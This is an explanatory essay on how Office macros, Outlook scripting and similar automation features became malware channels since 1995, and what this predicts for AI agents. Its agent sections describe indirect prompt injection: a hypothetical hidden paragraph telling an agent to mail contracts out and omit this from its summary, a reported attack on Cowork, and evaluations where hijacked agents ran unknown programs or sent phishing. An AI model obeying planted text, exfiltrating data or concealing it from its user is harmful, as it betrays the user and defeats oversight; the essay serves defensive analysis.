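# Desktop automation exploits since 1995 and what they predict for AI agents on personal computers

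## How desktop automation features become infection channels

An automation feature lets a program or operating system carry out commands without the user performing each step. A spreadsheet can replay recorded keystrokes, an email program can run a script, and Windows for many years could start a program when someone plugged in a USB drive. These features save work, and businesses came to depend on them. From 1995, attackers used them to spread viruses written as macros, which are small programs stored inside Microsoft Office documents. They later turned to email scripts, USB drives and PDF files.

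AI agents are the latest automation features. They are AI systems that take actions on a computer, such as editing files or running commands, to complete tasks given in ordinary language. Like the older features, agents handle material that strangers wrote. How well we can predict their future from the record since 1995 depends on whether attacks on them work the same way.

### A harmless macro and its permissions

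Microsoft's *Quick start*, a help page for Excel users, gives a typical example of a macro. An employee prepares a monthly report for an accounting manager and puts the names of customers with overdue accounts in bold red. She turns on Excel's recorder, does the formatting once and turns the recorder off. Excel saves her clicks and keystrokes as code in Visual Basic for Applications, the programming language built into Office, and next month she can repeat them with a single command.

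She can also open the code and change it, and someone who knows the language can write a macro from scratch to do things unrelated to office work. *Restricting Microsoft Office macros* (2012), advice from Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns of macros that steal sensitive data or lock its owner out of it. The code is stored in the file, so when the employee emails her workbook to a colleague, she sends the macro too.

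On Windows, a macro on the colleague's computer has the permissions of the user who is logged in. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that when someone logs on, the system checks the password and creates an access token, a record of that person's identity, groups and privileges. Every process that runs on the user's behalf carries a copy, and Windows checks it when the process tries to open a protected file. A macro runs inside Excel, so it has Excel's token, which identifies the user but doesn't record who wrote the macro's commands. If the macro starts another program, that program inherits a copy of the token, according to O'Reilly's *What Is a Token?*.

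There is a good reason to give macros the user's full permissions. The report macro has to open, change and save the customer file, and to mail the report to the manager, it would also need the employee's mail account. Windows lets programs create restricted tokens with some rights removed, so full permissions were a design choice. But removing a right breaks any legitimate macro that relies on it.

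### The steps of an attack

An infection channel is a route by which an attacker's instructions reach a computer and take effect there. Automation features become infection channels by much the same steps each time:

1. Content arrives from a stranger, perhaps as an email attachment, a web page or a file on a USB drive.
2. A program that the user trusts interprets part of the content as commands.
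3. The commands run with the user's permissions.
4. In some cases the commands send copies onward, to the user's contacts or to other drives. Malicious code that does this is a worm.

These attacks don't require a bug. An ordinary software exploit relies on a programming error, which the vendor can patch, but Excel runs a malicious macro because the feature exists to run macros. The vendor is limited to changing when the feature runs or what it can access, which is why so much of this history concerns defaults, the settings that apply unless a user or administrator changes them.

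The second step is an old weakness. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, traces it to the way most computers keep code and data in the same memory in *AI Injection Attacks*, on the blog text/plain. An attacker who supplies more data than a program has set aside room for can get the processor to run the excess as code. Web pages have a similar problem because they mix text with scripts. Engineers later added barriers in both cases. For example, they gave processors a way to mark regions of memory as data that must never run.

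The fourth step lets an attack spread beyond the people the attacker contacts directly. Each victim's address book supplies the next victims, who get the message from someone they know.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy because it holds authority for one purpose and an outsider gets it to use that authority for another. The term comes from systems architect Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

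Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to the files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the bills.

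The compiler had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when the staff gave it the extra permission, so Hardy could not point to a faulty line of code. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to which file. The first fix, a command for switching between the two, soon proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", objects that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having the right to write to that file.

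In the Tymshare case, the user attacked the company. With a malicious Office document, the user is the victim, because Excel runs with the user's authority and the stranger who wrote the macro benefits from it. Not everyone would call Excel a confused deputy here. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that exceeds its user's own permissions, as when an employee without access to the salary database asks an agent that does have access. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses it more broadly, for cases in which an attacker gets a more privileged component to make requests on his behalf. Only the broader sense fits desktop attacks, since the victim usually had permission to do what the macro did but never wanted it done.

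### Agents and prompt injection

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that works by predicting what comes next. On its own, a model only produces more text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surrounding software turns that text into action. The software gives the model a list of tools, such as reading a file or sending a message. The model writes a structured request for one of them, and the software executes it and returns the result as text, which can affect what the model requests next.

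A macro follows steps its author fixed in advance, whereas an AI agent takes a goal from its user and works out the steps as it goes, partly from what it reads along the way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists the ability to pursue loosely specified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems.

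Reading on the way is what exposes an agent to strangers. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is text placed in material an AI system reads that causes the system to follow the text's author and not its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has an AI system score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text with an instruction to approve the CV for interview, and the system may comply. This is the indirect form of the attack: the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and works only through the document. (In the direct form, a hostile user types the instruction.)

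*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Surapani et al., 2026) classes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes an agent to misuse the user's authority. Whoever writes a web page is entitled to decide what it contains, but not what a visitor's agent does next. The way current models process text keeps them from enforcing this distinction.

### A planted document in a folder

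Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of supplier contracts. One of them was emailed by a company the user has never dealt with. It has a paragraph near the end in tiny white type, which a person would not see against the white page. The paragraph contains instructions for any AI system that opens the file to send the other contracts to an outside address and leave this out of the summary.

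The agent opens the files. Software that extracts text from a document commonly discards the formatting, so the hidden paragraph reaches the model looking like any other. The model's input now contains two sets of directions, one from the user and one from the stranger. If the model follows the stranger's, it produces a request to the email tool, and the agent's software carries it out from the user's account. The user still gets a good summary. The document would be a worm if the paragraph also directed the agent to forward it to the user's contacts, and their agents opened it and did the same.

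In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack very like this one on Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. The attack used a Word document with concealed text, after a user had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential files.

Agents have been capable of the later steps for longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an agent command-line access to a stand-in for a user's computer, then planted instructions to download and run an unknown program. In another test, the planted text told the agent to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the agent often complied. The agent ran on a model from October 2024,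 so its success rates are out of date, but the effect of repeated attempts still matters. Over a set of five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single try and 80% when the testers could make 25. Unlike a macro, which does the same thing every time it runs, a planted instruction works with some probability, so an attacker who can repeat it with little effort gains by doing so.

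Later models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model gave way at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it triggered the target action and the agent's final answer to the user gave no sign of it. The contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack: they could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The paper therefore treats the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern, however, when one document can go to thousands of inboxes.

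The permissions in the third step vary more among agents than among macros. An agent can run under a separate account with limited access. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes such a design for Windows, in which the agent can access six of the user's folders. These include Downloads, which tends to hold files from strangers, and Documents, which tends to hold private ones. Tighter limits would make agents less useful, as they do macros. Lawrence points out on text/plain that an agent without access to the user's data and accounts could do little damage, but it also could not book a restaurant table and put the dinner in a calendar.

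### Four dates and the delay between them

Four dates make it possible to compare one feature with another:

1. The feature ships.
2. Its first public abuse occurs. A researcher's demonstration shows only that abuse is possible, and needs a label of its own.
3. The vendor makes the first protective change, which may be no more than a warning or an optional setting.
4. The unsafe behaviour is off by default for most existing users.

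The delay is the time from a feature's first public abuse to the date when it is off by default for most users. For example, if a feature ships in 2000, is first publicly abused in 2002, gains a warning in 2003 and is off by default for most users in 2012, the delay is ten years. Adding the warning doesn't shorten it. The final date often has to be estimated, because vendors announce when they change a default but seldom publish how many machines have received the change.

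Long delays also occur outside desktop software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the site's database runs them. Researchers described the technique in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Developers can prevent the attack completely by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command.

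For desktop features, much of the gap between the third and fourth dates comes from what protection costs the people who use the feature honestly. The Australian Signals Directorate rates the ways of handling Office macros, here from the 2023 revision of its advice:

| Approach | Security benefit | Friction for the business | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable all macros | Very high | High | Low |
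| Allow macros signed by trusted publishers | High | Medium | High |
| Allow macros from trusted locations | High | High | High |
| Let users decide, with extra safeguards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Let users decide, with no safeguards | Low | Low | None |
| Enable all macros | None | None | Low |

A stricter default is the most effective option and is easy to put in place, but it disrupts existing work. When it breaks an accounting department's monthly report, the department complains immediately, while the people it protects never learn that they escaped an infection. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to make their first protective change a mild one.

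Office 2007 displayed a bar at the top of documents that contained macros, and users could switch the macros on from there. They could start work without answering a warning first. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* lists user productivity as one of the principles behind the design. According to LCISD's *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros*, the default still left the decision to the user in 2016, although administrators could have chosen a stricter setting. The Australian Signals Directorate considers it unrealistic to expect users to decide correctly every time.

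The fourth date can remain uncertain even after a company decides to change the default. In 2022 Microsoft temporarily withdrew a new, stricter default for macros. The security company Kaspersky quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who attributed the withdrawal to "feedback". When a safer default comes only with a new version of a product, everyone who stays on the old version keeps the old behaviour, sometimes for as long as the computer lasts.

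## Office macros, 1995 to 2022

Starting with its first version, released in 1989, Word for Windows could run macros automatically. Its macro language, WordBasic, was a forerunner of Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) and reserved a few names for these macros. Word ran a macro called AutoOpen when the user opened the document containing it, and one called AutoClose when the user closed the document. A company could use them to put the date on a form or file a letter in the right folder.

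In December 1994, the researcher Joel McNamara built a virus from these parts. His paper, *Document Macro Viruses*, was a Word file containing a harmless copy of the virus. When the reader closed the file, the virus ran and displayed a dialog box at each step. McNamara listed what a hostile version could do, such as deleting files or mailing private ones to a stranger, and thought the method so simple that others would soon find it. He wanted software makers to add a dialog, on by default, that checked with the user before an automatic macro ran. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), McNamara kept his work secret until someone else released a virus of the same kind.

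People already knew that a spreadsheet macro could copy itself. This had never caused trouble in the popular Lotus 1-2-3 because its macros could reach files only through the menus, so the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen (Muttik, 1999, *Throwback Thursday*). Word's macros could copy themselves without the user seeing.

### Concept and the global template

Antivirus researchers first described Concept on 9 August 1995. It spread through Word's global template, a file called Normal.dot that Word loads each time it starts. The template holds the user's default styles, along with any macros that should work in every document. Joe Wells, in *Concept* (1996), took the virus apart. It moved from one document to the next as follows:

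1. The user opens an infected document, and Word runs the AutoOpen macro inside it.
2. AutoOpen checks the global template. A macro there called PayLoad means that Concept has already infected this copy of Word. One called FileSaveAs means that the user has a customised Save As command, which would get in the way. In either case the virus stops.
3. Otherwise, AutoOpen copies four macros into the template, including a FileSaveAs of its own, and a small box appears with the number 1 in it.
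4. A macro with the name of a menu command replaces that command. From now on, when the user chooses Save As or saves a new document for the first time, the usual dialog opens, but the virus's macro also copies itself into the document.
5. The user gives the document to a colleague, who opens it.

The author apparently meant the number in the box to count generations of the virus, but the code saved the count under one name and looked it up under another, so the box always displayed 1. The PayLoad macro never ran and contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point."

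Word allowed macros only in templates, so the virus had to turn each document into a template. McNamara had found that this was easy to hide. Word identified files by their contents and ignored their names, so a template could keep the .doc extension of an ordinary document.

Concept could not send itself anywhere, so it spread when people exchanged documents, which they did constantly and without suspicion because they had learned that only programs carried viruses. In August 1995 Microsoft accidentally sent hundreds of computer makers a compatibility-test CD with an infected document on it, according to *MS-Word Macro Viruses*, and soon afterwards another firm put infected documents on 5,500 copies of its own CD. Concept led the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*'s prevalence table from March 1996. That July, eight of the 24 scanners the magazine tested still missed it in their default mode.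 Many antivirus companies had needed to rewrite much of their software to look inside Word's file format, which was complicated and partly undocumented.

Word's existing protections were little use. An optional setting made Word ask before saving changes to the global template, which would have kept Concept out. But Wells pointed out that the message mentioned only "changes" to the template, not a virus, and that the default answer was Yes. Users who had forgotten why they turned the setting on would probably click Yes, and those who remembered might refuse a change they needed. Microsoft's manual also described a command that would start Word with all automatic macros off, but the company had issued a correction in November 1994, quoted by McNamara, saying that the command stopped only one of the five kinds. When Wells tried the command, Concept still infected his system.

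Ducklin (2022) recalls in *That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* that Microsoft called Concept a "prank macro" and avoided the word "virus". In July 1996, Wells was unsure whether Concept was the start of something larger, since no other macro virus had yet become common. In September 1999, Muttik put the number of known macro viruses at about 5,000 and called them the most prevalent kind of virus.

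### From a warning to a signature

Word 97 had roughly the dialog that McNamara had asked for, and it was on by default. According to *WD97*, an archived Microsoft support article, the dialog appeared when a document contained macros and read, in part, "Some macros may contain viruses that could harm your computer." It had buttons to enable or disable the macros and included advice to enable them if the user was sure the document came from a trusted source.

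This was poor advice against a virus like Concept, which arrived in files from colleagues who could be trustworthy and still not know the virus was there. People could also ignore the warning out of curiosity. Melissa, a Word macro virus of 1999, first appeared in a document that supposedly listed passwords for pornographic sites. It then mailed itself to people in each victim's address book, and Check Point Research puts the reported damage at $1.1 billion.

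Office 2000 took most of these decisions away from the user, although people who stayed on Word 97 still had to choose between two buttons. By default, Word 2000 and its successor, Word 2002, ran only macros that a trusted party had signed and disabled all others. A digital signature identifies the publisher of a piece of code and shows whether anyone has changed it since it was signed. Microsoft described this default in a 2001 security bulletin, which it issued because an attacker could alter a document so that Word's security check failed to detect a macro in it.

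Macro viruses declined after 2000. Check Point Research attributes this mostly to money, because malware writers were turning from mischief to crime, and a macro could not record keystrokes, intercept web traffic or steal card details. But McNamara had observed in 1994 that Word's macros could call code libraries outside Word, so skilled authors were less restricted than this account implies. Ducklin points to changes in Office that made it harder for macros in a template to copy themselves into clean documents. An attacker then had to prepare a malicious file and send it to each victim. The signature rule probably also helped, because a virus writer would have needed a signature that the victims already trusted.

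### Documents become downloaders

Malicious macros returned in the early 2010s. By then most users had learned not to run programs that arrived by email, but they still opened documents. Criminals sent documents known as downloaders, in which the macro only had to download an ordinary malicious program from a server they controlled and start it, so the limits of the macro language hardly mattered.

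Microsoft's defaults had also become looser. The notification bar in Office 2007 let users enable unsigned macros, and by Office 2010 this took one click on a button labelled Enable Content. After that click, Office marked the file as a trusted document and ran its macros the next time without showing a prompt. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, a guide for administrators, rates the setting behind the bar as only "partially protected".

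Office 2010 introduced a separate barrier, Protected View. It opens files from the internet as read-only and isolates them from the rest of the computer, mainly to contain documents that exploit bugs in Office. The user leaves Protected View by clicking Enable Editing, but macros stay off until the user also clicks Enable Content. The two prompts are easy to confuse because both appear as yellow strips above the document. Check Point Research writes as if Enable Editing started the macro. The Journal of Accountancy's *Cyberattacks via Excel add-ins jump nearly 600 percent*, which reports findings from HP, correctly describes leaving Protected View and enabling macros as separate steps.

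Attackers got past both safeguards by asking recipients to turn them off. A typical document looked like an invoice or a court summons, but in place of the text it had a picture with a message that the contents would appear once the recipient clicked the buttons above, often with an arrow pointing to them. Check Point Research has collected such documents since 2015 and has found hundreds of thousands, most of them downloaders for a malware family called Emotet. The company's software recognised lures by reading the words in the pictures, so some attackers distorted the pictures slightly to stop the software from reading them while keeping them legible to people.

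In early 2016, Microsoft added a policy to Office 2016 that let administrators block macros in files from the internet, and users could not override the block with a click. Martin (2016), in *Throwback Thursday*, noted that the policy arrived when macro malware was "once again on the rise". Companies with an IT department could switch it on across their networks. Small firms and home users would have had to edit obscure Windows settings, and probably few knew the option existed. The policy was still off by default in February 2022, according to Sophos' *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022).

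Attackers also went back to the macro language that VBA had replaced. It was part of Excel 4.0, released in 1992, and later versions kept it so that old spreadsheets would still work. In 2021, the security company Proofpoint observed almost 700 email campaigns with VBA macros and nearly as many with Excel 4.0 macros, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft announced in October of that year that it would disable the old language by default.

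Dynamic Data Exchange had a similar revival. It dates from the 1980s and lets one program request live data from another, so a Word report can, for example, display the latest figures from a spreadsheet. In 2017 researchers showed that a Word document could use such a request to start any program the attacker chose, without a macro, if the user clicked through some vague prompts. Attackers adopted the method within weeks. Microsoft at first defended the feature as a normal function, then turned it off by default in Word that December.

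### The Mark of the Web

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. For these files, a red banner with a button for learning more about the risk would replace the Enable Content button. Users who still wanted to run the macro would have to save the file, open its properties in Windows and tick a box marked Unblock. The block applied only to the Windows versions of Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word.

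To know which files to block, Office relies on the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to a file to record that it came from the internet. When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows stores a few lines of text alongside it, including a number for the zone it came from:

| Number | Zone |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user's own computer |
| 1 | The local network |
| 2 | Sites listed as trusted |
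| 3 | The internet |
| 4 | Restricted sites |

Office blocks macros in files marked as zone 3 (internet) but not zone 2 (trusted sites), so a company can exempt a website by adding it to the trusted list. Before applying the block, Office checks for other exceptions. It runs the macros if the file is in a folder that the user or administrator has designated as trusted, or if they carry a trusted publisher's signature. Otherwise, it follows any policy the administrator has set. If there is no policy, the macros still run if the user enabled them in that file before the change. If the user did not, Office applies the new default and blocks them.

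The label records how a file reached the computer, not who wrote it. A workbook with macros from an employee's own finance department gets the label if she downloads it through her browser from a site in the internet zone. The same workbook has no label if OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, syncs it to her computer. The label also requires a disk in Windows' NTFS format, so a file copied to a USB stick in the older FAT32 format loses it.

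### Announced, withdrawn and resumed

Microsoft began rolling out its default block on internet macros on 12 April 2022, to customers who receive Office updates early. Complaints followed as more people got it. In *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*, posted on Microsoft's forum on 30 June, software business owner akountourides (2022) was "hugely concerned" about the effect on clients. Angela Robertson, a Microsoft employee, replied the next day that she had passed this on.

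The withdrawal came to light on 6 July, when a user called Vince Hardwick asked in the comments under Microsoft's original announcement whether the company had reversed the change. Robertson confirmed that it had started to, because of feedback, and apologised for not announcing it first. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) preserves the exchange. Microsoft notified administrators on 7 July, and BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022) reproduces the notice, which promised improvements but gave no date for restoring the change. Microsoft later called the withdrawal temporary and said it was "fully committed" to the new default.

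Ducklin writes in *Office macro security* that many of the complaints came from organisations that shared files through cloud services such as OneDrive and SharePoint. They thought of these services as part of their own network but had not added them to the list of trusted sites. Windows therefore labelled their workbooks as coming from the internet, and Office blocked the macros.

On 20 July, Microsoft said it was resuming the rollout. It mentioned no change to the block itself, but it had rewritten its instructions for users and administrators, adding guidance on files in SharePoint or on a shared network drive. The block began to reach the main channel for subscribers on 27 July. Businesses on slower update schedules received it in October 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024.

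The delay for Office macros, counted from Concept to January 2023, is a little over 27 years. It could be longer for people who bought Office outright. According to Windows Central's *These 5 Microsoft Office apps will now have internet macros blocked*, as of February 2022 Microsoft had promised to extend the block to versions as old as Office 2013 but had set no date. The delay would be much shorter if counted to Office 2000, which disabled unsigned macros by default, but Microsoft relaxed that rule in 2007 and the worst years of macro crime came afterwards.

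### Where the attackers went

Security researchers could track almost month by month how attackers moved to another channel after one was closed, a pattern called displacement. Attackers first looked for ways around the label. They could put a malicious workbook inside a container, such as a ZIP archive or a disk image, which is a single file that Windows opens as if it were a disc in a drive. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* explains that the container got the label because it came from the internet, but the workbook inside was left unlabeled. Office therefore treated the workbook as a local file and showed the Enable Content button again.

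Attackers soon realized they could replace the workbook in the container with a Windows shortcut, a small file that normally opens a program. A shortcut can pass commands to the program it starts, so a victim who double-clicked one that looked like a document could install malware without opening Office.

Proofpoint counted email campaigns rather than victims, and found that campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reports that Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June. The slower update channels for businesses did not yet have the block, so many attackers must have moved away from macros in anticipation of it. Some of the fall has other causes. The period begins with the announcement about Excel 4.0 macros, and a single large gang could shift the totals. The group behind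 Emotet caused a jump in Excel 4.0 campaigns in March 2022, then went quiet in April.

The replacements rose and fell much faster than macros had:

| Carrier | Rise | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Disk images (ISO files) | Use up over 150% from October 2021 to June 2022 | Down sharply after a Microsoft fix in November 2022; 3% of container attachments in 2023 |
| Shortcut files (LNK) | Campaigns up 1,675% from October 2021 to June 2022 | Peaks in June and September 2022 |
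| HTML smuggling | Sharp rise from June to October 2022, and again in February 2023 | Down 96% in 2023 compared with 2022 |
| OneNote attachments | Six campaigns in December 2022, over 50 in January 2023 | Very few after March 2023 |

The early figures come from Proofpoint. *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (CyberScoop, 2023) reports the figures from Proofpoint's later research, and the comparisons for 2023 come from IBM's review of malicious email that year. The percentage for shortcuts is so large partly because hardly any attackers had used them before. In HTML smuggling, the attachment is a web page whose script assembles the malicious file on the victim's computer, so the finished file never passes through a mail filter.

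It was hard to predict when attackers would move away from macros and what they would use instead. HP had already counted 588% more attacks through Excel add-ins, files that add functions to Excel, in the last quarter of 2021 than in the quarter before. Proofpoint's researchers initially expected add-ins to replace macros, but they saw only a slight increase, and add-ins remained much less common than disk images or shortcuts.

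OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, has no VBA macros to block, but a user can embed any kind of file in a page. In the usual attack, according to Proofpoint, the attacker hid a script behind a picture of a button that told the reader to double-click to view the document. OneNote displayed a warning, and if the reader dismissed it, the script ran and downloaded malware. The embedded files did not carry the Mark of the Web until Microsoft quietly fixed this in early 2023, according to SecurityWeek. In April, Microsoft blocked embedded files of the most dangerous types. By then the wave, which had begun about four months earlier, was largely over.

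The block worked against macros. IBM recorded 93% less spam with VBA macros in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March. Its effect on the number of infections is less clear, because all these figures count what attackers sent, not how many people fell for it. Check Point Research had hoped in February 2022 that the extra trouble and expense would drive some of the least skilled criminals out of business. The more capable groups had the resources to experiment. One that Proofpoint calls TA570 had relied almost exclusively on macros, and afterwards tried as many as six different methods in a single month. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* reports that groups tended to copy each other's new techniques within weeks or months.

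Some attackers turned to a bug in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had patched in November 2017, betting that many companies had never installed the update. IBM found it to be the most common exploit in malicious email in 2023. Others sent links, in the email or inside a PDF. A company can block all disk images with little disruption, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to email one, but it can't do the same for links and PDFs. Links have since overtaken attachments for delivering malware, according to ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat*.

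## Outlook scripting and the email worms of 1999 and 2000

Concept, the Word virus of 1995, reached new victims only when people exchanged documents. Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, emailed itself to new victims. It could do this because Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program, took commands from other programs as well as from the user.

These commands make up Outlook's programming interface, which lets other programs look up contacts and read, write and send messages. Handheld organisers used it to copy contacts from the PC, and Word used it to send a form letter to everyone on a customer list. *Outlook Tips and Techniques* (Mosher, 2000) put the number of Outlook add-ins at several hundred, in addition to the tools that companies had written for themselves. Outlook carried out the commands as the logged-in user, regardless of who had written the program that issued them.

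### Melissa and the first warning

Melissa appeared on Friday 26 March 1999, in a document posted to an online discussion group about sex. Whalley (1999), in *Melissa*, thought it "almost entirely uninteresting" as a macro virus, apart from its mailing routine. When someone opened the document with macros enabled, the virus worked as follows:

1. It turned off Word's macro protection, so that the user would get no warning in future.
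2. It started Outlook and logged on as the computer's usual user.
3. It went through every address book and wrote a message to the first 50 entries in each. The subject line was "Important Message From" and the user's name, and the text said that this was the document the recipient had asked for.
4. It attached the open document and sent the message.
5. It left a mark in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, so that it would not send the messages again from the same computer.

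Melissa also infected the user's other documents, some of which were confidential. When someone opened an infected document on a computer from which Melissa had not yet sent mail, it mailed that document out too.

Melissa sent itself to fifty entries per address book, but it counted a whole group address as one entry. Address books on company servers held many group addresses, so the virus could reach far more than fifty people from each one. One large organisation reported 400,000 to 500,000 messages in under three hours before it shut down its mail servers. Microsoft had only two of its five incoming mail servers running that weekend. CERT/CC (1999), the security incident centre at Carnegie Mellon University, knew of no new vulnerability that the virus exploited.

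Explore.Zip followed a few months later and spread by replying to messages already in the victim's inbox. The recipients had written to the victim first, so the usual advice not to open attachments from strangers didn't protect them. KC Lemson, who tested Outlook's handling of attachments, describes Microsoft's response in the company's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1*. Her team thought that many users didn't realise how dangerous attachments could be, so it built a patch that warned users when they tried to open certain types of file, in the hope that they would think twice. The patch also made them save the file to disk before opening it. According to Mosher, Microsoft released the first of these patches in July 1999.

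### ILOVEYOU and Windows Script Host

Melissa needed Word to run its macro, but the next big worm needed only Windows Script Host to run. This part of Windows runs script files, which are plain text files of commands. Administrators use it for chores such as setting up printers, and many of their scripts are in VBScript, a relative of the language in Office macros. When a user double-clicks a VBScript file, Windows Script Host runs its commands with the user's permissions. Those commands can include instructions to Outlook.

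On 4 May 2000, people around the world received a message with the subject ILOVEYOU, which asked them to look at an attached love letter. The attachment was a VBScript file called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. *The ILOVEYOU Worm* (Bishop, 2001) points out that Windows would hide the .vbs extension, so the file looked like harmless text.

*Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm* (Bishop, 2000) describes what the worm's script did when someone opened it. The script copied itself into system folders and changed the registry so that Windows would run it again at every restart. It set the browser's home page to the address of a program that stole passwords. Then it used Outlook to mail itself to every address in the user's address books, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. Because of a bug, it skipped any address book with a single entry. It recorded each recipient in the registry to avoid mailing anyone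 twice, and after each restart it mailed any contacts the user had added since. Finally, it searched the computer's own drives and any shared network drives for pictures and scripts and replaced them with copies of itself, so a user who double-clicked what had been a photo ran the worm again.

By 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had received reports from more than 650 sites, covering over 500,000 affected computers. CNN (2020) puts the figure at over a million in the first five hours, and says that the House of Commons, Ford and Microsoft took mail servers offline. Many organisations tried to filter messages by subject line, but copycats changed it. One version, which Bishop calls "a very successful idea", told recipients that someone had charged about $300 to their credit card for a Mother's Day present and that the invoice was attached.

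By then, Microsoft's warning had been available for about ten months. Lemson saved every copy of ILOVEYOU that her colleagues sent her because she wanted to know who had opened the attachment. Each message also recorded which version of Outlook had sent it, and many of her colleagues had the patched version. She took this as proof that the warning had failed.

The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Lemson could not count the colleagues who heeded the warning and sent her nothing. Some of the senders may not have seen a warning. Mosher notes that the patch for Outlook 97 did not cover VBScript files, and that Microsoft added them to the list for Outlook 2000 in a later service release. Even so, Lemson's colleagues worked for Microsoft and had lived through Melissa. If a warning didn't stop them, it was unlikely to do much for the general public.

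### The June 2000 update, part by part

Microsoft put aside a lot of other work on Outlook to produce the Outlook Email Security Update. It announced the update on 15 May and planned to release it the following week (Microsoft, 2000), but released it on 8 June. Lemson says the team had identified three main problems: users could open the dangerous file, and a virus could then collect addresses from Outlook and use it to send copies of itself. The update addressed each problem separately and also restricted scripts inside messages.

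Outlook now hid attachments of more than 35 types, including programs and VBScript files, so that users could neither open nor save them. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office division, told an interviewer for Microsoft (2000) that this took "the guesswork" out of deciding whether an attachment was safe. The team kept the old warning for a second list, which administrators could use for less dangerous types such as ZIP files. Drawing up the main list took a lot of work, partly because Microsoft feared that another software company might sue if Outlook blocked its file type. Word documents were not on the main list, so the other parts of the update had to limit the spread of a virus like Melissa.

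The second part guarded addresses, to keep worms from reaching new victims. When a program tried to access an address, Outlook displayed a dialog box with "No" as the default answer. Lemson's team also had to block other routes, because addresses appear in the headers of stored messages and in quoted replies, and a program could find them by running a search. To avoid a prompt for every address during a legitimate task, users could allow access for up to ten minutes at a time. Before the update, many administrators had used a cruder defence against Melissa, putting 50 dummy entries at the top of the company address book so that the virus would pick those instead of the real ones.

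Outlook also asked for permission whenever a program tried to send a message, and the user had to wait five seconds before the "Yes" button became available. Lemson explains that without the delay, a computer could send hundreds of copies before its owner understood what was happening. The wait would also slow down a worm that could press the button itself. ILOVEYOU sent each address a separate message, so it would have needed 50 approvals and over four minutes to reach 50 contacts. The delay applied to legitimate programs too, and Microsoft warned that emailing a form letter to 100 people would take more than eight minutes, with someone at the keyboard to approve each message.

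The last part of the update dealt with scripts in the message itself, which could run without an attachment. Outlook used Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, to display formatted messages, and applied the browser's security zones to them. By default it put messages in the Internet zone, which allowed basic scripts. In Outlook 98, such a script could run when the user merely previewed the message. The update moved messages to the Restricted sites zone and turned scripting off there. Neither Melissa nor ILOVEYOU had needed such a script to spread by email, but blocking attachments would not have stopped a worm that used one.

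On 9 May, six days before the announcement, Bishop had proposed something like the second part, denying scripts access to the address lists. He was unsure how much this would reduce Outlook's usefulness, which Microsoft's customers soon learned from experience.

### The backlash

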